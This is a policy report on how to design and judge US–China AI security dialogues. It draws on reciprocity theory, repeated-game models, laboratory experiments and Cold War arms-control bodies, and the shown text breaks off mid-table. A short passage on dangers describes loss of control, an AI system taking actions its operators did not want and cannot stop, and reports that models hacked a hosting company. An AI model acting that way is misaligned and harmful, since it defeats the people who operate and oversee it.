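# How to structure and evaluate US-led AI security dialogues: expertise, measured results and reciprocity

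## What AI security dialogues are and what it means to measure them

An AI security dialogue is a series of meetings in which governments, or people with access to them, exchange information about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and look for ways to reduce those dangers. The United States holds such talks with its allies and with China. The talks with China matter most, because companies in the two countries build nearly all of the most capable AI models and each government sees the other as its main rival in AI.

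In September 2026 the United States and China set up a standing dialogue. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and Beijing calls it the China–US AI Dialogue, according to the official announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both names refer to the same body, the 2026 AI Dialogue. The American name can mislead because researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. In US government statements, "super intelligence" covers AI in general, because President Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead.

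Both governments gave the new body the modest purpose of exchanging views on risks and benefits. Officials can do that for years without achieving anything, but they can also learn something valuable that never appears in a public statement. Anyone who designs or judges such talks must therefore decide who should take part, how to identify the results, and how two rivals can keep the exchange fair.

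### Dialogues, negotiations, treaties and hotlines

Participants in a dialogue may explain a policy, describe a danger or compare testing methods without signing anything. In a negotiation, each side bargains towards agreed terms, and the talks fail if no terms emerge. One possible product is a treaty, a written agreement that binds states under international law and, in the United States, needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. A dialogue doesn't have to produce a treaty, nor does it require a hotline, which is a line of communication for emergencies with people at both ends who know what to do when a message arrives.

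Governments often mix these forms. The New York talks of September 2026 took place inside a trade negotiation. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's commerce ministry placed them "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The two governments also agreed to set up an incident channel, which is similar to a hotline and has named contacts and procedures for telling each other about a serious AI incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that some people compare it to the Cold War "red telephone", and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to tell the other.

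These differences affect how to judge success. A negotiation can be judged by whether it produces an agreed text. Inspectors can, at least in principle, check whether a state complies with a treaty, and anyone with access to a hotline can test it by sending a message. A dialogue has no built-in standard of success, so unless the participants choose one beforehand, its defenders and critics will each choose their own afterwards.

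A confidence-building measure is a modest step, such as a notification or a visit, that makes each side's conduct easier to predict without limiting its forces or technology. It goes further than talk but stops short of a treaty. The classic example is advance notice of a large military exercise. In a speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks with China, described two possible equivalents for AI, neither of which would restrict what either country builds. He expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

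### Three tracks

Diplomats classify dialogues by who attends. In Track 1 talks, officials speak for their governments, as Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did when they met in New York.

Track 2 dialogues involve only non-officials, such as scholars, company researchers and retired generals. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since 2019.

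In Track 1.5 dialogues, serving officials attend in a private capacity and meet with outside experts. In May 2026, the newsletter aisafetychina reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua center, wanted the two countries to hold scenario exercises on AI risks. Such an exercise would be a Track 1.5 meeting if, for example, a Treasury official and a Chinese diplomat took part without speaking for their governments and worked through the imagined incident with engineers from AI companies.

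Officials in a Track 1 meeting can commit their governments but usually keep to instructions, while scholars in a Track 2 meeting can discuss ideas freely but can't make commitments. The limits of Track 2 showed after the first official talks in Geneva in 2024, when the governments held no further formal discussion of AI risks for two years. Non-officials kept meeting during that time, yet Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, still called for a revival of Track 1 at Davos in January 2026.

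### The dangers on the agenda

The first danger is misuse by non-state actors, in practice criminals and terrorists. A capable model could help them break into computer networks or work on a biological weapon. They might steal a model, download an openly released one, or persuade a commercial chatbot to ignore its safeguards. National borders offer little protection, since attackers can use models from other countries. Bessent put this danger at the center of the American case for talks. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that after the May 2026 summit in Beijing, he spoke of a protocol to ensure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

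Loss of control is a different problem because it can happen without anyone intending harm. It occurs when an AI system takes actions its operators did not want and cannot promptly stop. Current systems can already attack computers. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, in the summer of 2026. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, has warned that a loss of control could set off nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. President Xi Jinping has said that AI should remain "always under human control".

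Military accidents are the third concern. An AI system that helps to pick targets, steer a drone or read radar data may make a mistake, and the other side may think the action was ordered. Xiao has warned that malfunctioning AI systems could look like deliberate attacks, and even a civilian program running out of control in a foreign power grid would fit that description. Bessent likewise said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two militaries have a separate project on crisis communications and agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum for it, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

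The list could easily grow. *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, which Brookings published after Xi and President Joe Biden decided in November 2023 to open official talks, observed that "AI" in US–China meetings can refer to self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, face-swapping apps or ChatGPT. China also objects to American controls on chip exports, and the United States objects to Chinese surveillance. Brookings warned that unless officials agreed on common objectives, they would create another forum for the "ritual airing of grievances".

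### Who takes part

On the American side:

- The Treasury leads the talks with China, and Bessent handles tariffs and AI with the same Chinese counterpart.
- The State Department conducts US diplomacy in general and helped to lead the Geneva talks.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models.

On the Chinese side:

- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts China's diplomacy and confirmed in May 2026 that the two presidents had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue.
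- The Ministry of Commerce takes part in the trade consultations that hosted the New York talks on AI.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet, including chatbots and other AI services open to the public.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese institutions. It resembles CAISI in name more than in function, since it is not a government testing agency.

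AI companies build the models and know the most about how they behave. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Roytburg reported that in September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared rules and a way to report incidents across borders.

The people who can evaluate a model thus mostly work in different offices from the people who can make binding commitments for a government. In this report, we call this the expertise–authority gap.

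### From Geneva to Shenzhen

- 14 May 2024, Geneva: American and Chinese officials hold the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, an event that the news item *US and China consider official talks on artificial intelligence* dates to this day.
- November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi agree that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi agree to establish a government dialogue on AI.
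- 20 September 2026, New York: Bessent and He discuss AI during trade talks, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).
- 25–26 September 2026, Washington: after Xi's state visit the governments announce the 2026 AI Dialogue and the incident channel, with a further round due in November, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi discuss AI at their third summit of the year, on a date given in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

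China's commerce ministry called the New York meeting the "first" dialogue on AI. It was the first within the trade consultations, but the Geneva dialogue took place more than two years earlier, under a different US president and with different officials.

### Reciprocity and symmetry

Both governments say they want a fair exchange, and often call it "reciprocity". The White House promises "a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China" in the full title of its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's September visit. Bessent has spoken of "balance and reciprocity". Cai Cuihong, a scholar of AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, puts reciprocity first among three principles for cooperation. They do not all mean the same thing by it, and much confusion comes from treating reciprocity as another word for symmetry.

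Reciprocity means that what each side contributes depends on what the other contributes and roughly matches it in value. Symmetry means that both sides have the same form of obligation, rank, access or procedure, whatever the value of their contributions.

Suppose two governments each send ten experts to a meeting on model testing. One group has run the tests and has permission to discuss them, while the other has instructions to listen and take notes. The delegations are the same size, but the exchange isn't reciprocal because only one side's experts can answer questions. An exchange can also be reciprocal when the contributions are very different. If one government explains how a safety test failed and the other warns about a criminal group that is trying to steal models, the two contributions may be worth about the same.

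Symmetry appeals to officials because they can count delegates, match ranks and divide speaking time without knowing anything about AI. The value of what each side shares is much harder to judge. In the trade talks, Bessent and He could plan tariff cuts on US$30 billion of goods in each direction because both sides could measure the exchange in money. Testing methods and early warnings have no such common measure. Their value may also depend on who receives them, since a test that one country's laboratories have used for years could be new to the other's.

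Cai's version includes mutual exchange on incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses), but adds a condition about who defines the frameworks. Cai thinks China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States alone had defined. On this account, a dialogue could involve an equal flow of information and still be unfair if one side had defined its framework alone.

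### Output, outcome and impact

Evaluators of public programs separate three levels of result, and the same levels apply to diplomacy. An output is what a dialogue directly produces, such as a meeting or a text. An outcome is what participants or governments then do differently. Impact is the resulting change in risk.

The incident channel shows how widely outputs, outcomes and impact can differ. The September announcement is an output, as a list of contacts and a written procedure would be. An outcome would be that, when an AI company reports a runaway system to its own government, officials warn the other government within hours, where earlier they would have kept quiet. The impact would be a lower chance that either government mistakes an accident for an attack. A government can produce the output without achieving the outcome or the impact, for example by announcing a channel that officials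 are afraid to use.

Everybody cares about impact, but it is nearly impossible to measure for rare disasters. If no AI accident leads to a military crisis over the next five years, the channel may have helped, or there may have been nothing for it to prevent. An outcome is easier to observe, but someone still has to show that the dialogue caused it. For example, aisafetychina wrote that the Geneva talks "produced" the 2024 nuclear statement. The talks did come first, but Biden and Xi might have made the statement without them. Even if the talks did lead to it, the statement is an output, whereas a change in how either country's armed forces use AI in nuclear command would be an outcome.

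The same caution applies to Shenzhen. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One participant's spoken account is a less substantial output than a joint text, and an outsider could not learn from either whether any commander had received new orders.

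Outcomes are usually the most useful level to check. They are more directly related to the danger than communiqués are, and outsiders can sometimes observe them if the two sides wrote down beforehand who would do what and by when.

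## Theory and experiments on reciprocity between rivals

No court can order Washington or Beijing to hand over a warning it promised in writing, so each government must find it worthwhile to keep contributing. Political scientists, game theorists and psychologists have studied for decades when rivals cooperate without outside enforcement. Most of their evidence comes from computer simulations, laboratory games and Cold War diplomacy, so applying it to secret information about AI takes some care.

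### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

The political scientist Robert Keohane distinguished two kinds of reciprocity in the journal International Organization (1986). In specific reciprocity, specified partners exchange items of equivalent value, as when two neighbors swap a ladder for a lawnmower. In diffuse reciprocity, people define equivalence less strictly, may treat their partners as a group, and rely on norms of obligation, as when villagers help with one another's harvests.

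Keohane wrote in the notes to *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986) that the sociologist Peter Blau had suggested the distinction by contrasting economic with social exchange. In economic exchange, the parties specify the benefits precisely and need no trust. Social exchange is sequential and somewhat indefinite, and takes place within a general pattern of obligation.

In a dialogue based on specific reciprocity, officials have to record what each side gives and receives. They might agree that one method of testing models is worth two incident reports, set a date for delivery, and stop if the other side fails to deliver. Without a common measure of value, each government is likely to overrate what it gives. Diffuse reciprocity requires less record-keeping, but officials have to tolerate an imbalance for months or years and remember who helped whom, which is difficult if the delegations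 keep changing.

Keohane thought specific reciprocity more appropriate where norms of obligation are weak, as they usually are in world politics. They are weak between the United States and China. But Blau's point that economic exchange needs no trust fits goods better than information. A buyer can inspect a shipment of soybeans before paying, but a government that inspects a secret testing method has already received it. One side usually has to go first, and *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* points out that the first mover risks exploitation and must trust the other side. Exchanging AI secrets item for item therefore requires some of the trust that specific reciprocity was supposed to make unnecessary.

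### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two governments each discover a dangerous flaw in AI models every month. Each decides whether to share its discovery without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one government's payoff in points.

| | The rival shares | The rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **The government shares** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
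| **The government withholds** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

If the game is played once, each government does better by withholding whatever its rival does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the rival shares, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival withholds. Both therefore withhold and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shared.

Repetition can change the result. Let δ be the weight a government puts on the next round compared with the present one. A δ of 0.5 means a point next month counts for half a point today. δ is lower if a government is impatient or thinks the talks may soon collapse. Suppose both governments share until one withholds, after which neither shares again.

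A government that keeps sharing gets R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A government that withholds gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Sharing is at least as good if R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a government gains by cheating today, and the denominator is the gap between the best payoff and the payoff after cooperation breaks down. Sharing is worth more than cheating when δ is 0.6 (7.5 points against 6.5), but less when δ is 0.4 (5 points against about 5.7).

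A side with a technical lead learns less from the other's discoveries and gives away more by sharing its own, so it might value mutual sharing at 2.6 instead of 3. Its threshold then becomes (5 − 2.6) / (5 − 1) = 0.6. If both governments put a weight of 0.55 on the future, the follower wants to continue and the leader wants to cheat. Equal obligations can therefore fail even when both sides gain from them.

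The follower could compensate the leader with something else. If it transfers 0.2 points a round to the leader, both value cooperation at 2.8 and both thresholds are 0.55. If it transfers 0.4, the leader's threshold falls to 0.5, but the follower's rises to 0.6. Contributions are better when the giver loses little and the recipient gains a lot, as may be the case with a warning about criminals trying to steal the other side's models.

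Meeting more often also helps. A government that gives next year's payoffs a weight of only 0.4 gives next month's a weight of about 0.93 if it discounts at a constant rate. Twelve small exchanges a year are therefore easier to sustain than one large one, if each side can detect cheating within the month.

A fixed end date weakens the incentive to reciprocate. If both governments know that the tenth meeting is the last, neither has a reason to share at it. Neither then has a reason to share at the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting, back to the first. Keohane noted that this reasoning depends heavily on perfect information, and that a little uncertainty can make reciprocity rational even in a game of fixed length.

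The most serious omission is secrecy. The basic game assumes that each side sees what the other did, but a government that receives no warning can't easily tell whether its rival had one. If the government notices only a fraction *d* of withheld warnings, a rival that cheats gains 2 points now and expects to lose only 2*d* points in each later round, so the threshold becomes 1 / (1 + *d*). If the government notices one withheld warning in four, the threshold is 0.8. With these numbers, poor detection does more damage than the technical gap.

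The game also has only two moves, while real officials can share half a finding or strip out the useful details. A government cannot take back information it has shared, so if the recipient uses a safety method to build a stronger model, the loss to the sender may last much longer than one round.

### How people play the game

A δ above the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If two governments each expect the other to withhold, both will go on withholding, and neither can do better by changing course alone.

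*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled laboratory data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and more than 157,000 choices, to examine how often people cooperate in practice. After each round, a random draw decided whether the game would continue, so the chance of another round served as δ. People cooperated more when cooperation could last in theory, but many still defected. Cooperation rates were high only when cooperating remained attractive despite doubts about the other player.

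Such doubts raise the minimum δ at which sharing is worthwhile. If a government thinks its rival is equally likely to follow the sharing rule or to withhold every time, δ must be at least 1 − (R − P) / (T − S), which is 0.6 for the follower and 0.68 for the leader. A dialogue can lower this minimum if it gives each side good reason to expect cooperation.

Experience also affected how strongly people responded to the chance of another round. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising that chance from about 0.1 to 0.9 would increase cooperation in the opening round from 49% to 62% among people playing their first repeated game. By their fifteenth game, the estimated increase was from 20% to 81%. Governments can't practice an AI dialogue fifteen times, so they may respond to the prospect of future benefits more like the beginners.

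Participants in most of these experiments couldn't talk to each other, unlike participants in a dialogue. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) let players communicate before they chose their strategies, derived a different threshold for this case, and found it useful for predicting cooperation in the laboratory. Communication can evidently affect whether cooperation starts, but players in such experiments know the payoffs, while officials comparing secret testing methods do not.

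### Tit-for-tat and the misread signal

Ending all cooperation after one offense is a drastic rule, and few governments would adopt it. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for better rules by inviting people to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. He held two tournaments, the first with 14 entries and the second with 63, and tit-for-tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its opponent did in the previous round. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, it isn't designed to outscore its opponent, and it is easy to understand.

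Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving programs running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times, using the payoffs in the table above. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions. However, the field suited it, because Axelrod had already published the results of the first tournament and many entrants had designed programs that resembled tit-for-tat or cooperated well with it.

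A well-known weakness of tit-for-tat is that one mistake can start a cycle of retaliation. Suppose the American and Chinese governments both use it and have shared everything until March, when American officials wrongly conclude that Beijing has withheld a warning. In April the Americans withhold in return, while the Chinese, who saw the Americans share in March, keep sharing. In May the Chinese retaliate for April, while the Americans copy China's April move and share. The two sides continue to alternate, each averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Only another mistake can end the cycle, and it could leave both sides withholding every round.

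Knight and colleagues tested the effect of errors by reversing 1% of all moves at random. Average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat lost its lead. One program that overtook it, by Otto Borufsen, plays much like tit-for-tat but has routines for breaking out of mutual retaliation. It also stops cooperating with opponents that appear random or hostile. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair, because the entrants of 1980 might have written more forgiving programs if Axelrod had told them to expect errors.

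*Generous* tit-for-tat leaves some offenses unpunished. In the example, the Americans would sometimes share in April anyway, which would end the quarrel. A *contrite* version accepts punishment for its own mistake without retaliating. According to *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, generosity works well against players who haven't adapted to errors, and contrition restores cooperation even faster among players who have. But contrition works only if the side at fault knows it. It would help if a Chinese ministry discovered that it had forgotten to send a warning, but not if American officials had misread what China did, because then neither side would believe it had made a mistake.

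People respond to errors in a similar way. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that errors reduced cooperation when a partner followed strict tit-for-tat, and that a more generous partner could limit the damage. One of their everyday examples is an email that goes unanswered because a network failed, which could also happen on an incident channel.

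A rival can exploit generosity by cheating on purpose and hoping for forgiveness. Cheating once brings a gain of T − R, or 2 points. If the other side forgives with probability *q*, the cheater expects to lose (1 − *q*) × (R − S) in the next round, or 3 × (1 − *q*) points. Ignoring the discount on the future, cheating brings no net gain as long as *q* is no more than one in three. This safe rate of forgiveness falls as the rival gets less out of cooperation, to one in thirteen for a rival that values it at only 2.6 points.

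Tournaments can show which rules recover from errors and which can be exploited, but they are less useful for predicting what two particular states will do. In the same 1986 issue of International Organization, the political scientist Joanne Gowa objected that Axelrod's framework understated the influence of what happens inside states. Her objection applies to AI because a company that discovers a flaw may never tell its own government, in which case the other government would be punishing officials for withholding information they didn't have.

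### Announced steps

Tit-for-tat offers little help to rivals who already distrust each other. If both players are withholding and each copies the other's last move, they will withhold forever. In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy for ending this deadlock, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT). One side announces that it wants to reduce tension, then takes a small conciliatory step that it has described in advance. It invites a response but does not make the step conditional on one. If the rival reciprocates, the next step is larger. If the rival takes advantage, the initiator retaliates in proportion and then returns to conciliation.

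Unlike parallel action, in which each country improves AI safety for its own reasons, GRIT is meant to draw a response from the rival. A government using GRIT might announce a date for publishing a method of testing whether models help with biological weapons, publish it on that date, and invite the other side to publish something comparable.

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and several colleagues tested GRIT in the laboratory, using prisoner's dilemma games in which people unknowingly played against a prearranged program:

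- Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, set 32 groups and 32 individuals against one of four programs for 30 rounds. The GRIT program stated its general intention, announced its choices and sometimes retaliated when players exploited it. A competitive program used its announcements to deceive, and another played tit-for-tat.
- Lindskold (1979), in *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction*, varied who moved first. The 96 participants chose before, after or at the same time as an opponent that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and always in the last ten. In the middle ten it either followed GRIT or carried on as before.
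- Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, compared two handwritten notes, which 48 participants received or didn't receive after the tenth round. One in effect offered cooperation if the participant cooperated, and the other promised it outright.

In experiments of this kind, people have generally cooperated more with an opponent who announces conciliatory moves and carries them out. The evidence on retaliation is less clear. In one experiment, people whose attacks had met with equal retaliation were at first more cooperative when the opponent later made honest promises, but the effect faded. In another, with 120 participants, GRIT combined with tit-for-tat worked no better than GRIT alone.

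The experiment with groups is the closest to diplomacy, since delegations make decisions together. Lindskold and Finch's notes also match a choice negotiators face, between "we will if you will" and "we will". But participants could see after every round whether the opponent had kept its word. When a government announces "we have told you everything we know about this incident", the other side can't check. GRIT is therefore better suited to visible steps, such as publishing a test or inviting observers. Its opening steps should also be small enough that the initiator can accept getting nothing back.

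### Reciprocity among the great powers

Governments have armies, voters and intelligence services, which laboratory volunteers lack. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Goldstein and Freeman studied whether the United States, the Soviet Union and China reciprocated each other's behavior between 1948 and 1989. They used event data, which researchers compile by using news reports to record who did what to whom. A threat receives a hostile score and a trade agreement a friendly one. Adding up the scores for each period produces six series, one for each country's treatment of each of the others.

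Goldstein and Freeman then used vector autoregression to estimate how much each series depended on its own past and on the past of the other five. If Soviet behavior towards the United States regularly becomes friendlier after a friendly American act, and the change isn't just a continuation of earlier Soviet behavior, that is evidence of reciprocity.

Goldstein and Freeman found such responses among all three powers and concluded that reciprocity had helped to improve relations, though progress was uneven, in a pattern they called "two steps forward, one step back". They regarded Mikhail Gorbachev's conciliatory policy in the late 1980s as an enlarged version of Osgood's plan. Bureaucratic routine also explained much of what the three governments did, since ministries tend to repeat what they did the month before. If a rival does not respond to one friendly step, the cause may therefore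 be inertia more than refusal, which is a reason to continue for several rounds before drawing conclusions.

The finding extends beyond the Cold War. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* applied the same method to computer-coded events between 12 pairs of countries and found reciprocity in nearly all the pairs that were in sustained conflict.

Event data have the advantage of describing real governments, but they cover only what reporters could see. A confidential warning about a stolen AI model would be missing from the data, while a warm communiqué would count as cooperation even if nobody had shared anything useful. The scores measure how friendly an act was but indicate little about its value to the country that received it. Two governments may also appear to respond to each other when both are reacting to the same outside event.

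The scores also don't show whether the governments considered the exchange fair. *Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002), which examined Russian-American relations from 1947 to 1997, identified four patterns of reciprocity. In one, both sides insist on equal value and make every concession conditional. In another, neither side cares about the value or timing of individual concessions. In the other two, the governments care about both value and timing but accept an imbalance in one of them. For instance, the United States and China could accept AI warnings of unequal value as long as each arrived promptly, or accept a late reply as long as it was valuable enough to justify the delay.

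## What Cold War arms-control practice shows

From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, set up arrangements to warn each other, check on each other and raise complaints. Each government expected the worst of the other and kept most important information secret. Many founding texts and some transcripts are now public, so outsiders can see who attended, how often they met and what each side had to give.

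### Admirals and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely enough to collide, and each side's aircraft flew low over the other's ships. The United States proposed talks on preventing such incidents in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Smith wrote in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs were discussing a practical problem away from political attention. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

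*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) lists rules that require ships to keep well clear of each other, not hinder the other navy's formations and avoid maneuvering in busy shipping lanes. Each navy also gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. According to the Federation of American Scientists, naval attachés in the two capitals pass on information about incidents, and the two sides meet every year to review the agreement. The first review led to a 1973 protocol banning simulated attacks on non-military ships.

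Both navies gave up the freedom to harass each other, and neither had to scrap a ship or reveal a secret. A captain can see at once when the other side breaks a rule, so the detection problem that weakens reciprocity over secret information hardly arises. The expertise–authority gap was also small, because the admirals at the review meetings understood ship handling and could give orders to captains.

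Americans and Russians were still meeting for reviews as late as July 2017, at Newport, Rhode Island, although there had been breaks of several years, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article. Dangerous behavior also continued. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over passage through Soviet territorial waters that the agreement did not settle. In November 2017, a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the same sea. Agreed rules can prevent misunderstandings between captains, but they are less useful when a government wants to intimidate.

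### A private room for complaints

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) ended in May 1972 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defenses against missiles, and an interim agreement that limited missile launchers. That December the United States and the Soviet Union signed a *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) to create a body that would work out the details and handle complaints. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it wanted to Geneva at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. Under the commission's regulations, the commissioners took turns as chair.

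The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) is the transcript of a secret hearing that the government soon declassified. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, testified that the commission had held 15 sessions and was in its sixteenth. His predecessor Sidney Graybeal said that the United States had raised eight questions about Soviet compliance and that four of them were important. A State Department report printed with the testimony describes what became of them:

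- The Soviet Union appeared to be testing an air-defense radar against ballistic missiles, which the ABM Treaty forbade. The activity stopped a short time after the Americans complained.
- American intelligence noticed new silos that might have held missiles. Soviet officials said they were for launch control, and the Americans eventually agreed.
- The new SS-19 missile was much bigger than the one it replaced. Washington had announced its own definition of a "heavy" missile in 1972, but Moscow had never accepted it, and the SS-19 stayed.
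- The Soviet Union fell behind schedule in dismantling old launchers, admitted it and finished the work late.

The Soviets complained too, but Graybeal thought their only legitimate concern was the shelters the Americans had put over Minuteman missile silos, which made it harder for satellites to see what was going on. The United States later made the shelters smaller.

The end of the suspicious radar activity and the move to smaller shelters both count as outcomes. The SS-19 case shows the limit of such a body, which could clarify a shared rule but not enforce one that only one side had accepted.

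Buchheim and Graybeal both gave much of the credit to privacy. Neither side could publish the proceedings without the other commissioner's consent, so officials could ask about something suspicious without the press immediately announcing a violation. Buchheim conceded that this conflicted with the American preference for openness. To address this, the government briefed congressional committees on any specific understandings. Graybeal added that the rule did not let either commissioner veto what the US government might decide to release.

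Graybeal also told the senators that the Soviet Union regarded secrecy as a national asset and expected something in return for giving any of it up. An equal exchange of data therefore required a larger concession from Moscow than from Washington, which had already published a good deal about its own forces. During the SALT negotiations, General Nikolai Ogarkov even asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians in the Soviet delegation, who were not supposed to know about them.

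The declassified record *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* shows Graybeal and his Soviet counterpart, General Ustinov, congratulating each other on their success, though neither was a neutral judge of their own commission. The commission did worse with a large radar that American satellites spotted near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983. The ABM Treaty did not allow a radar there, but Soviet officials insisted that it was for tracking objects in space, and Moscow conceded the violation only in 1989. During this dispute, the commission still produced two "common understandings" in a two-month session in 1985, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported.

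### Message centers

In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defense ministry. Warner, by then a senator, had campaigned for such centers with Senator Sam Nunn, who hoped officials would use them to manage crises together. The governments settled on a narrower role, in which duty officers exchange written messages around the clock, mostly routine notices such as the date of a missile test. The agreement also calls for representatives of the centers to meet at least once a year.

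A channel used every day has an advantage over one that officials save for emergencies, because staff find out daily whether the equipment works and the translations make sense. If one government stops sending notices, the other also learns that something has changed. Both sides give the same kind of information, although a notice is worth more to the country with fewer satellites.

In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for cyber incidents as well. In October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow not to interfere in the American election. The warning arrived, but nobody outside government can say whether it changed any Russian decision. Outsiders would have the same difficulty judging proposed AI counterparts to the centers.

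### An experiment at each other's test sites

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States then refused to ratify it for years because officials suspected that the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit. The suspicion was partly due to geology. The rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the rock under the main American site in Nevada, so a Soviet explosion can look larger from a distance than an American one of the same size.

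In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to settle how to measure the size of nuclear explosions. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk in September. The Americans favored a method that uses a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred seismic stations, which require less access to the test site.

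Each country gave the other access to one test, where the visitors could try their own instruments. They only had to measure a single number, the yield, so scientists could compare measurements without explaining how their bombs worked. In 1990 the two sides agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty finally entered into force that December.

The experiment probably wasn't the only reason, since many seismologists already believed the Soviet Union had kept to the limit and relations were improving quickly. But it gave skeptical American officials their own data and introduced weapons scientists from the two countries who later worked together on securing Russian nuclear material. In an AI version, testers from both countries might run the same evaluation on the same openly released model to find out why their scores differ.

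### Equal limits and unequal cuts

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The rule was the same for both, but the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles because it had many more of them.

New START, the nuclear arms treaty in force from February 2011 to February 2026, also had equal limits. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to the text reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The table compares the two treaties. Its New START totals come from the State Department for March 2012 and the Arms Control Association for February 2018.

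| | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|
| INF missiles destroyed by mid-1991 | 846 | 1,846 |
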